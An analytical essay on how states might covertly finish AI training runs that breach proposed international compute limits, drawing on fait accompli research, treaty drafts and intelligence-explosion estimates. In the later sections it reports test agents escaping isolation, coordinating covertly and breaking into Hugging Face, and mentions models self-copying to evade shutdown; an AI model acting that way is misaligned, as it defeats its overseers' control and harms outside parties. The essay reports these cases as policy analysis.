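# Fait accompli strategies and racing to finish prohibited AI development

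## The problem of a violation that is already finished

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one side takes on its own before the other side can respond. The other side must then accept the new situation or bear the burden of reversing it. The usual example in international politics is a state that moves troops into a disputed strip of land, digs in, and leaves its neighbour to decide whether the strip is worth a war. The political scientist Dan Altman has found that states gain territory this way far more often than through threats. A state can use the same strategy against an arms control agreement by secretly finishing a banned weapon, which leaves the other parties with much the same choice. The international limits on AI development that researchers have proposed in recent years are probably vulnerable to it too.

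Suppose that two states, A and B, agree to cap the computation that anyone may use to train a single AI model. A year later, A announces that it has a model trained with a hundred times the permitted amount. B no longer needs inspectors or spies to prove the violation, since A has admitted it. B can demand that A delete the model, but it has no good way to check that no copy survives. Sanctions would hurt A but would not remove the model. B could break the cap too and try to catch up, which would end the agreement. Or it could bomb A's data centres, which might start a war and might not destroy the model.

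### What a training run leaves behind

Much of B's difficulty comes from the fact that a finished AI model is a set of numbers, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. A training run is the computation that sets these numbers. The computer feeds examples into the model (mostly text, for a language model), measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights so that the next output comes slightly closer, repeating this an enormous number of times. Once the run ends, the model's owner can copy the weights like any other file and use the model on far less hardware than the training took.

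Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, such as multiplications, each of which is one FLOP. Ordinary processors would take far too long, so developers use specialised AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has become a common yardstick for these chips, and an H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware, from any manufacturer, that matches the performance of one H100. The most advanced models need thousands of such chips working together for weeks or months, in data centres that are expensive and use a lot of power.

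While a prohibited training run is still going on, other states can in principle find the building and stop the work. Once the run is over, what the violator gained is stored in a file that fits on a few portable drives.

### Deterring a violation and undoing one

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat that people often confuse. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from starting an action. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is a threat meant to make someone stop or undo an action they have already begun or finished. For example, a man who hears that his neighbour plans to build a garage partly on his land might use deterrence and say "build there and I'll take you to court". If he returns from a long holiday to find the garage already built, he would have to use compellence and say "pull it down or I'll take you to court".

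The threat of a lawsuit is harder to make work once the neighbour has built his garage. Before then, he can give way by doing nothing, and he can say he never meant to build. Afterwards he has to demolish something he has paid for, in view of the whole street. The man making the threat is also worse off, because he has to set a deadline and sue if the neighbour misses it, whereas before the garage went up he could simply wait.

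B's position changes in the same way when A makes its announcement. Before then, B's threats were meant to keep A from starting or continuing the run. Afterward, they have to make A give something up. B is in one respect worse off than the man with the garage, who can at least see whether it is gone.

Arms-control specialists faced a version of this problem in 1961, when negotiators in Geneva were discussing a ban on nuclear tests. Much of the argument was about whether seismographs and inspections could catch a cheat. That year Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that a government tempted to cheat considers what others will do once they know. If it expects little more than angry speeches, he argued, even a perfect inspection system will not deter it. Iklé had little faith in world opinion as a penalty, and he warned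 that the injured government might find reasons not to act.

One way to put Iklé's point is that the expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the consequences. If the consequences are close to zero, raising the chance of detection achieves very little. A's announcement is the extreme case, because it makes detection certain but leaves open Iklé's question of what happens afterward.

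### What a limit on training might look like

The most detailed draft of an AI limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far smarter than humans, built with anything like current methods, would probably lead to human extinction. That belief explains how strict their terms are. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would sort training runs by size:

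| Size of the run | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval; the coalition monitors it |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

The draft's upper limit is low enough that people could keep using models like DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both openly available in 2025, but nobody could train another one on that scale. By the draft's estimates, training these two models took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, respectively.

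A second rule would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, together outside a monitored site. The two rules fit together because so few chips take a long time to do a large training run. An H100 running at half its rated speed in low-precision arithmetic performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A party developing AI in secret would have to gather many more chips to make much progress soon, and the draft relies on this to make cheating visible. Coalition members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the few factories that make them, and at first keep inspectors on site at the monitored locations.

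The thresholds would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as training methods improve. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a little over a year later it would drop below 10^22, where runs are not monitored. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as the size of runs. The research restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, since developing ideas doesn't require a physical facility, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the work.

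Scher and colleagues' plan leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep the benefits of current AI. They concede that a state breaking the agreement might therefore move quickly and leave the others little time to stop it. Such an advance past the agreed limit, open or secret, is called a breakout. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might mean a breakout would take a decade or more, but they judged that too costly. They rely instead on verification and the will to enforce, which in their draft ranges from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting a project. They also insist that a halt must come before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which requires far more intrusive measures.

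### What would follow a violation

The AI literature comes closest to answering Iklé's question in a few paragraphs of Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about when an agreement should end. Finke assumes a cap on training computation much like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO, and sorts existing proposals by what would follow a breach. In some, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator's work by withholding a key. In the rest, a breach would be handled as treaty breaches usually are, through sanctions or a referral to the United Nations Security Council.

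Finke plans for the case without keys, in which the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The Security Council would add little, since the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Finke argues that reputation matters most if states with advanced AI still have something to gain from trading with states that lack it, which he calls uncertain. If he is right to doubt it, the penalty would be weakest when the finished model is most valuable.

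A state planning a fait accompli would rather cheat on an agreement than withdraw from it, because it wants to avoid giving notice. Finke recommends that signatories keep a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has so far built a frontier data centre. That warning would let the other signatories restart their own programmes, or threaten the departing state while it still has nothing finished to defend.

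In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published a different design, called "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* proposes what Axios' *First look* describes as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly and in view of one another, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of around 2030.

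According to the plan, cheating would not be worthwhile. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. Under a flat cap, by contrast, everyone else stands still and even a slow secret project pulls ahead. This difference matters less during the temporary pause in frontier research that Semafor reports as part of the plan, because the open projects are not moving then either. The reasoning also depends on the cheat being short of chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the case in which both governments learn a far more efficient training method, and each could then use it without the other finding out.

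### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Diplomacy is a long way from any of this. The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks lapsed when the administration changed in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026), and in September they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Both governments' statements describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added on 10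 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. The claim rests on his word, since no written statement released after the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides keep to the agreement, it governs how armed forces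 use AI and does not limit what anyone may train.

Trump's remarks were mixed. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" together with Xi, but also as saying that "whoever wins SI wins". At the same summit he declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The two presidents will next meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

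As far as is publicly known, no state had accepted a binding international limit on AI training by late November 2026, so there were no violations to study. Evidence about how a violation would unfold has to come from draft treaties, formal models, and older cases in which states seized land or built weapons before anyone stopped them.

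## How states take gains before opponents can respond

Most research on faits accomplis is about disputes over land, partly because changes of control leave records that historians can find and date. The basic idea is easier to see in a robbery.

### Force, threats and snatching

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, describes three ways an armed robber might take the wallet a rich man is holding. He can shoot the man and take it, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over, which Altman calls coercion and is equivalent to Schelling's compellence. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back, which is a fait accompli.

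States have gained territory by conquest, by threat and by fait accompli. Iraq overran all of Kuwait in 1990. Germany obtained the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in 1938 by threatening war. Russia took Crimea in 2014, betting that neither Ukraine nor NATO would fight to recover it.

Altman notes that a fait accompli only works for limited gains, because the victim still has its army and could use it. Unlike a state using brute force, the state making a fait accompli is trying to avoid a war rather than win one. It also doesn't need anyone to believe its threats beforehand. A robber whose gun looks like a toy can't scare someone into handing over a wallet, but he can still grab it. Credible threats become useful afterwards, when the state wants to keep what it took.

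People often use "fait accompli" more loosely. *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* (Kofman 2020) criticises American defence planners for applying it to hypothetical invasions of Taiwan or the Baltic states. These would be large wars that the attacker hoped to win quickly, and even a quick conquest isn't a fait accompli if the victim is certain to fight.

The concept extends beyond land. The dissertation *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* defines it as any one-sided change to the status quo in a dispute over who gets what. Security scholars often cite Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as an example, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security. Kofman also includes moves to gain military position, such as the Soviet deployment of missiles in Cuba in 1962.

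### Crimea, step by step

Ukraine could survive losing Crimea to Russia, but the loss was large. The US Army officer Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, puts it at 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of Ukraine's navy. Kofman treats Crimea as an outlier because most faits accomplis involve small islands or rugged borderland where few people live.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 relied on surprise. On 27 February armed men without insignia occupied the regional parliament, and similar troops soon surrounded Ukrainian bases. Moscow denied for weeks that they were its soldiers, which gave other governments room to dispute who they were while the troops strengthened their positions.

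Russia then staged a referendum on 16 March, and President Putin signed an annexation treaty two days later, less than three weeks after the parliament was seized. Colas counts one Ukrainian casualty.

In February Russia would have had to start any war over Crimea, but by late March Ukraine could recover the peninsula only by firing first on Russian troops. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this reversal: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". Oran Young called the fait accompli "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate", a phrase that War on the Rocks later repeated.

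The shift matters because a government that starts a war has to justify it to its own people and allies, and has to take the first irreversible step. If Ukraine had fought for Crimea, it would have been choosing a war with a much stronger neighbour. On 24 March, its government ordered its remaining troops to leave the peninsula.

This advantage probably disappears when a state tries to take too much. In The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Zachary Keck judged that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought if Russia had tried to take Kyiv when it annexed Crimea. Ukraine did fight when Russian forces advanced on Kyiv in 2022.

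### How often states do it

The best-known figures come from an article that Altman published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2017. He treated a land grab as an attempt to take a small part of another state, which leaves out attempts to conquer a whole country such as Iraq's in Kuwait. He then compared the territory that states gained by land grabs with the territory that others handed over after a publicly declared threat. Keck quotes Altman's totals for the whole period and for the years since 1945, and subtraction gives the earlier years:

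| Period | Land grabs that took territory | Cessions after a public threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| Whole period | 112 | 13 |

Altman's total of 112 land grabs includes 28 cases in which the victim immediately moved to retake the land. There is some logic to counting these separately, since the victim is also seizing ground without asking, but the total covers only 84 distinct episodes. Counting each episode once lowers the ratio of land grabs to coerced cessions from almost 9:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1.

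Land grabs ran at about 1.1 a year both before and after 1945, even though there were far more states in the later period to commit them. The table therefore doesn't really support Keck's conclusion that faits accomplis were on the rise. The big change is that states almost stopped gaining land through open threats.

The data show that states that gained territory in the last century usually did so by taking it and waiting to see what happened. They don't show that a fait accompli is more likely to work than a threat, which would require knowing how many of each failed. The comparison probably also undercounts coercion, because a government that gives way after a private warning wouldn't appear in it.

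Altman's book *Taking Territory*, published this year by Cornell University Press, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from the Dartmouth institute where he was once a postdoctoral fellow. Unlike the earlier figure of 112, this total counts attempts instead of gains and includes large conquests, but the pattern is similar. Before 1945, states attempting conquest often started a war and then occupied large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Altman finds, however, that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945.

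### Why seize what a bargain could deliver

A fait accompli seems wasteful because moving troops is expensive and might start a war. Both sides should prefer a deal that gives the taker most of what it would have seized anyway, so the question is why they don't make one.

In 2016, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar published a mathematical model of the military fait accompli. The model is game-theoretic, meaning that each side picks its best move given what it expects the other to do. War on the Rocks describes his explanation as a commitment problem, in which a deal might exist that would leave both sides better off, but they can't rely on each other to keep it.

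A much simpler illustration than Tarar's own model gives the flavour. Suppose a strip of land is worth *g* to the state that wants it, and seizing the strip would cost *c*, including the risk of a fight. The owner could offer a share worth *s* instead, and the other state thinks there is a probability *r* that the owner would really hand it over. If a broken promise leaves it with nothing, seizing is the better choice when

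*g* − *c* > *r* × *s*

If the strip is worth 10 (*g*) and seizing it costs 2 (*c*), a seizure leaves the taker with 8 and the owner with nothing. A deal that gave the taker 9 and the owner 1 would be better for both. But the owner could use the weeks of negotiation to station troops on the strip, which might raise the cost of seizing it from 2 to 9. The owner would then have little reason to hand over what it had promised. The taker would have to be about 89% sure of getting its 9 for the deal to be worth more than an immediate seizure. If it was only 50% sure, the deal would be worth 4.5, and it would seize the strip instead.

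Even asking for a deal has a drawback. Lan Ngo, a political scientist who has studied how victims respond to land grabs, argues in The National Interest's *South China Sea* that a demand reveals what a state wants and gives its target time to prepare. The owner may also distrust its neighbour. If it gives up nine-tenths of the strip, it may reasonably wonder what will stop the neighbour from taking the rest.

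This logic applies to governments that weigh gains against costs, and some land grabs are hard to explain that way. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the material or ethnic value of disputed land mostly can't explain the seizures since 1945. They think actors more often want to be seen taking the land, and they trace many of these attempts to military officers trying to advance their careers. In the inequality, these motives would add to *g* a private reward that no territorial deal could match, which would also make such states harder to deter with small changes in costs.

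### What the victims do

Besides accepting the loss or attacking, a victim can threaten an attack, impose sanctions, or carry out a fait accompli of its own. Altman thinks that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, Japan might respond by occupying the smaller ones that were still empty.

Doctoral research on territorial cases suggests that victims don't immediately try to reverse the loss about a third of the time. They tend to hold back when the land isn't vital and when patience might bring a better settlement or help them deal with a more pressing danger.

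Ngo adds that publicity matters. In 1976 Argentina quietly occupied Southern Thule, a remote British island in the South Atlantic, and the British government kept the news from parliament and the public for eighteen months. When Argentina openly seized the Falklands in 1982, Margaret Thatcher sent the navy. Ngo argues that neither place was worth much to British policymakers, so public humiliation explains the different responses. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because the Falklands had some 1,800 inhabitants and Southern Thule had none. Ukraine protested loudly when it lost Crimea in 2014 but made no military attempt to retake it. Ngo says that Ukraine responded at once to recover the peninsula because the territory was so important, but the case suggests that even a very public loss of valuable territory doesn't always lead to a military response.

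Victims who try to reverse a land grab succeed more often than not, according to the same doctoral research. If a third of victims don't try, and between half and all of those who try succeed, takers keep their gains in roughly one-third to two-thirds of cases, at least at first.

Threats alone have rarely reversed a fait accompli. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, Onishi (大西, 2023), a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, examined 104 compellent threats from an existing dataset, made between 1946 and 2001. He found ten cases in which a state used military threats to try to make another undo a fait accompli. Only the American demand that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba succeeded. The other nine failed and led to fighting. Of all the post-war threats in the dataset, one in three succeeded.

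The ten cases suggest that faits accomplis are unusually hard to undo by threat, but they are too few to prove it. Even if each threat had a one-in-three chance of working, ten threats would produce one success or none about a tenth of the time.

Threats failed in nine of Onishi's ten cases, but in six of those nine the victim or its allies later restored the old situation by force. Britain recaptured the Falklands, for example, an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, and Ethiopia took back the disputed town of Badme from Eritrea in 1999. Counting Cuba, where the threat worked, seven of the ten gains were eventually lost. This helps explain why most attempts at reversal succeed even though threats usually fail.

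Onishi traces the failures to what the states taking the gains believed. In five cases they thought their opponent wouldn't use force, in seven they thought they could cope if it did, and in some they believed both. These beliefs were often wrong. Argentina made no plans to defend the Falklands against a British return, and it dismissed repeated American warnings that Britain was preparing to fight and would win. The Argentine junta had meant to land, withdraw its troops and negotiate. But after crowds celebrated the seizure, it declared that Argentina would never leave, and after that a retreat would probably have brought down the junta.

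The doctoral findings are compatible with this. Takers tend to give up when they discover that they have underestimated the victim's resolve, but in Onishi's cases they generally discovered this only through fighting, sometimes a good deal of it. Colas similarly reads Altman's research as showing that a vigorous military response during the seizure is often enough to defeat it.

Selection effects affect all of these numbers. A government that expects a strong response usually won't attempt a fait accompli, so those that go ahead are disproportionately ones that have already convinced themselves the victim won't fight or can't win. Onishi argues that they are slow to change their minds, so later threats are aimed at an unusually stubborn group. One in ten may be a fair guess for how often a threat works after a seizure, but that doesn't mean the same threat would have failed beforehand, because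 the data leave out the governments it deterred.

Victims also self-select, since those that try to take their land back are likely to care about it and think they can win, which raises the success rate of reversal. Had Ukraine attacked in March 2014, with its navy mostly gone and its bases surrounded, its chances would surely have been worse than average. The high success rate is therefore a poor guide for a victim that has good reasons to hold back.

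### When the strategy is most attractive

Speed and surprise give a state that seizes territory an advantage over both the victim and anyone who might help the victim. Before a seizure, outsiders can send troops or mediate. Afterwards, as Ngo points out, they would usually have to use force to reverse it, and few want to. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 if repeat seizures are excluded. Only the seizure of the Falklands led to a war, and no third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of these cases.

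Surprise is harder to achieve where soldiers are already present. Most faits accomplis since 1990 have targeted places without a garrison, according to Colas, though this may partly be because states don't garrison land they care little about. Altman recommends tripwires, which are small forces that couldn't stop an invasion but whose loss would make it hard for their government to stay out of the fight. The Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War were a tripwire. Sweden's decision to station a small force on the island of Gotland follows the same reasoning, and Kofman praises it as a cheap precaution.

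The stakes must also be low enough that the victim would rather accept the loss than retaliate. In Maass's model, a rival accepts a fait accompli when the harm from retaliating would outweigh the influence it could expect to save, now and later. Maass finds the strategy most attractive to a state that expects further gains, but a victim that expects more seizures has a stronger reason to resist the first one. The taker therefore has an incentive to present its aims as modest and legitimate. Hitler, for example, appealed to national self-determination when he annexed Austria.

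Kofman argues that judgements about what a territory is worth matter far more than the military balance. Onishi describes seven governments that expected military success when they took territory, which suggests that this expectation matters more than Kofman allows. But these cases don't refute him, because several of the governments badly misjudged the balance, and extra ships may do little to deter a government that has already decided its opponent won't send them.

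Ambiguous rules make it easier to take something without clearly crossing a line. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, finds that two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical grey area, either an island between two countries' main territories or an unclear stretch of border. He argues that a gain in such a place is less likely to provoke war. Measuring how much the ambiguity adds would also require knowing how many grey areas nobody tried to seize. Still, two-thirds is a large share, because grey areas make up a small part of the world's territory.

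States also advance through gaps in each other's red lines around a territory without openly firing. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons. Rather than force their way through, the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade, which left Moscow to decide whether to shoot down the planes. Altman uses the crisis as one of his two main case studies of this tactic.

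Finally, the strategy is more attractive when the gain is hard to reverse. Maass argues that a state using it should try to change the situation so thoroughly that nobody could realistically restore the old one. Retaliation might then satisfy an angry public, but it won't recover what the victim lost. In the South China Sea, for example, a rival could have objected to China's artificial islands, and perhaps obstructed the work, while China was still piling sand onto the reefs. Now that the islands have runways and garrisons, removing them would mean attacking a Chinese military base.

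## What finishing a prohibited AI model secures

A state that breaks a limit on AI training, like one that builds on a disputed reef, reaches a point after which others can no longer take away what it has gained. That point is harder to locate with AI, because a violation goes through several stages and each produces something different.

### The stages of a violation

The table follows a state that breaks a training limit in secret, from collecting the chips to using the model widely:

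| Stage | What exists afterwards | What others can still stop or destroy | What they can't undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gathering chips | Undeclared hardware | The chips, the building and its power supply | Very little |
| Research | Better training methods | The team's work and its access to chips | What the researchers have learned |
| Training | Weights, including versions saved along the way | The rest of the run | Copies already stored elsewhere |
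| Further training | A more capable or more specialised model | Any later improvement | Copies of the improved model |
| Internal use | Discoveries, software, perhaps a better model | The chips that run the model | Discoveries already made |
| Wide deployment | Armed forces, firms and a public that rely on the model | Large-scale use | Copies in public hands |

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates how reversible several developments are, assuming a limit like the one in the draft agreement from MIRI, where he works. He rates governments losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress and the training of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

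Chips need a building, power and cooling, so anyone who finds them can seize them, disable them or cut off their electricity. But they may be hard to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, outsiders could detect most sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them, but actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice.

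At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in just over a day. Passing it would bring almost no advantage, because anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times that much training compute. A state that wants a strategic gain has to go far beyond the limit, which means keeping its chips hidden for longer.

A government can disband a secret research team, but it can't make the members forget what they found. By the estimates Barnett cites, better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A team that loses its chips after finding such a method will need fewer of them for a second attempt. Governments might still catch a secret team at work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that states respect limits on research, some of them aimed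 at covert projects. Barnett adds that so few people can advance the field that others might notice if a government recruited the best of them.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, so a run in progress is still a large target. Stopping the run may still leave the violator with a partly trained model, because developers save the weights at intervals as checkpoints. A raid two-thirds of the way through would prevent the last third of the training, but the latest checkpoint may already be better than any model the agreement allows.

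After the main run, developers train the model further for particular kinds of work. In mathematics and programming, for example, the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers might keep improving one model in this way instead of starting another long run. A state could therefore start from a model it had trained legally. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it into a dangerous one, so by his standard the irreversible step may come before this stage.

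Barnett says that a cluster of only a few chips can run a finished frontier model, and inspectors would struggle to find every cluster that small. A violator that saved only the weights and a few chips could therefore still run the model, but it would have very little of the AI labour available to a leading developer. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at AI research, one leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if running costs stay near today's.

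A violator that published the model's weights would make them almost impossible to recall, but it would also give them to its rivals. It is more likely to build the model into its armed forces and industry. Barnett expects people to resist giving up AI they have come to depend on, which would make it harder for their government to yield to foreign demands. He also considers models that could copy themselves onto new servers and evade attempts to shut them down. A RAND report he cites explores measures against such models as extreme as electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the internet, but Barnett thinks even these might fail.

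### Why weights are hard to take back

Barnett calls verifiable deletion of a model's weights an unsolved problem, and puts the weights of the leading openly available models at only about one terabyte. Training creates many copies, because many chips hold the weights at once and checkpoints add more. Even if inspectors required tamper-proof logs of the whole run, the developer might still extract the weights through a side channel, which means reconstructing data from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outside thief, because the chips are in the developer's own building.

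The difficulty of verifying deletion hurts even a violator that wants to give way. Suppose that A deletes every copy of its model after months of sanctions. B can't confirm this, so it has little reason to lift the sanctions. A can foresee that, so it has little reason to delete anything. A compellent threat works better when its target believes that the pressure will stop once it complies.

A settlement over chips is easier to verify than one over model files, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power but not that a file has no copies. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors with access to data centres could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without new technology. If the parties don't trust subtler monitoring, Barnett suggests as a last resort that they disconnect their chips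 and let a rival's inspectors check.

Strong security could keep a model's weights inside a single data centre, which Scher and Thiergart consider a promising way to monitor how the model is used. But the security has to be in place before training starts, and a covert project wouldn't ask outsiders to install it.

Even if every copy of the model were gone, the methods for building it would remain. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan by the research group Forethought, describes a violator that keeps sending its weights and research findings to other locations while it works in secret. If its rivals then destroy its data centres, it begins the race to rebuild with a large head start.

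### How a model differs from seized land

A state whose rival has secretly trained a model may not know that anything has happened. Even after an announcement, it doesn't know where the copies are and has to guess how good the model is. When a state loses territory, by contrast, it knows what land it has lost and can see whether the other side's troops have left.

Copying makes the model much harder to destroy. If a violator stores it in ten places, an attack that destroys nine of them still leaves a working copy. But copying can also help the victim. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that current security can't prevent states from stealing models. Even if B can't take the model away from A, it might therefore be able to steal a copy, which would end A's lead without undoing the violation.

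Holding seized land requires troops, who cost money to supply and whom the victim can attack, while keeping a stored AI model requires only secrecy. But a violator that wants to use its model on a large scale must also protect the chips that run it.

The advantage a model gives its developer shrinks as others catch up, unlike land, which stays useful for as long as its new owner holds it. In open competition, catching up is quick. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months.

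If the other parties keep to the agreement, they will take longer to catch up with A, because they have promised not to train anything comparable. Suppose A used a hundred times the permitted computation to train its model, while everyone else trains at the cap with improving methods. If those methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, the compliant states will match A's model after about four years. If the factor is 60, they will match it after a little over one year. Restrictions on research, such as those in MIRI's draft, would extend A's lead further.

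### Using a model without revealing it

A state that takes land has to hold it openly, but it could keep a finished AI model secret for years. To benefit from the model, however, the state has to use it, and some uses are much easier to notice than others.

The owner of a secret model would draw attention with new weapons, a sudden rise in industrial output or an ultimatum. Using the model for intelligence work or computer-based research would be less noticeable. British commanders in the Second World War, who could read German ciphers, often sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy before attacking it, so that the Germans would think the plane had found it. The model's owner could disguise its successes in similar ways, but a long run of successes would be hard to explain.

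A government that lost control of a prohibited model could also expose the whole project. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, which it was supposed to be running in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that agents in the group, running on models OpenAI had not released, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

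A state would probably gain the most from secretly using the model for AI research, which happens mostly on computers and produces a better model that the state can also keep secret. The value of a finished model therefore depends heavily on how fast it could improve its successors.

### Whether a finished model is decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if only one state had superintelligence, its rivals might be as outmatched as the Aztecs were by the conquistadors. They describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation and warn that it could give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

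Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe how a short lead might grow into something like this. A model that can do AI research helps build a better one, which does the next round of research faster. They call the result an intelligence explosion if it compresses years of progress into months or less. They think a state could use such an explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

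Some of the evidence comes from AI companies. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. It also reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of its research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done.

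Chan and colleagues also rely on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but new ideas get harder to find, and *r* shows which effect is stronger once AI does all the research:

- If *r* is below 1, progress fades.
- If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady pace.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates.

Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, though these are highly uncertain. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A three-month lead could then amount to two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, likewise expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind,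 making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

So far there is little sign of such an acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes a rough calculation from September which suggests that the feedback loops are still too weak to sustain one, though they seem to be getting stronger. In August the think tank IFP described the evidence as limited and mixed. Anthropic's own tests put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors, but independent tests by the research institute Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

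A covert project would also struggle to start an intelligence explosion. Ord argues that the most extreme growth requires the time between model generations to keep shrinking towards zero, but training runs can currently take three months or more. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows whether they do. If they do, a secret team with a small fraction of the world's chips would be among the first to stall.

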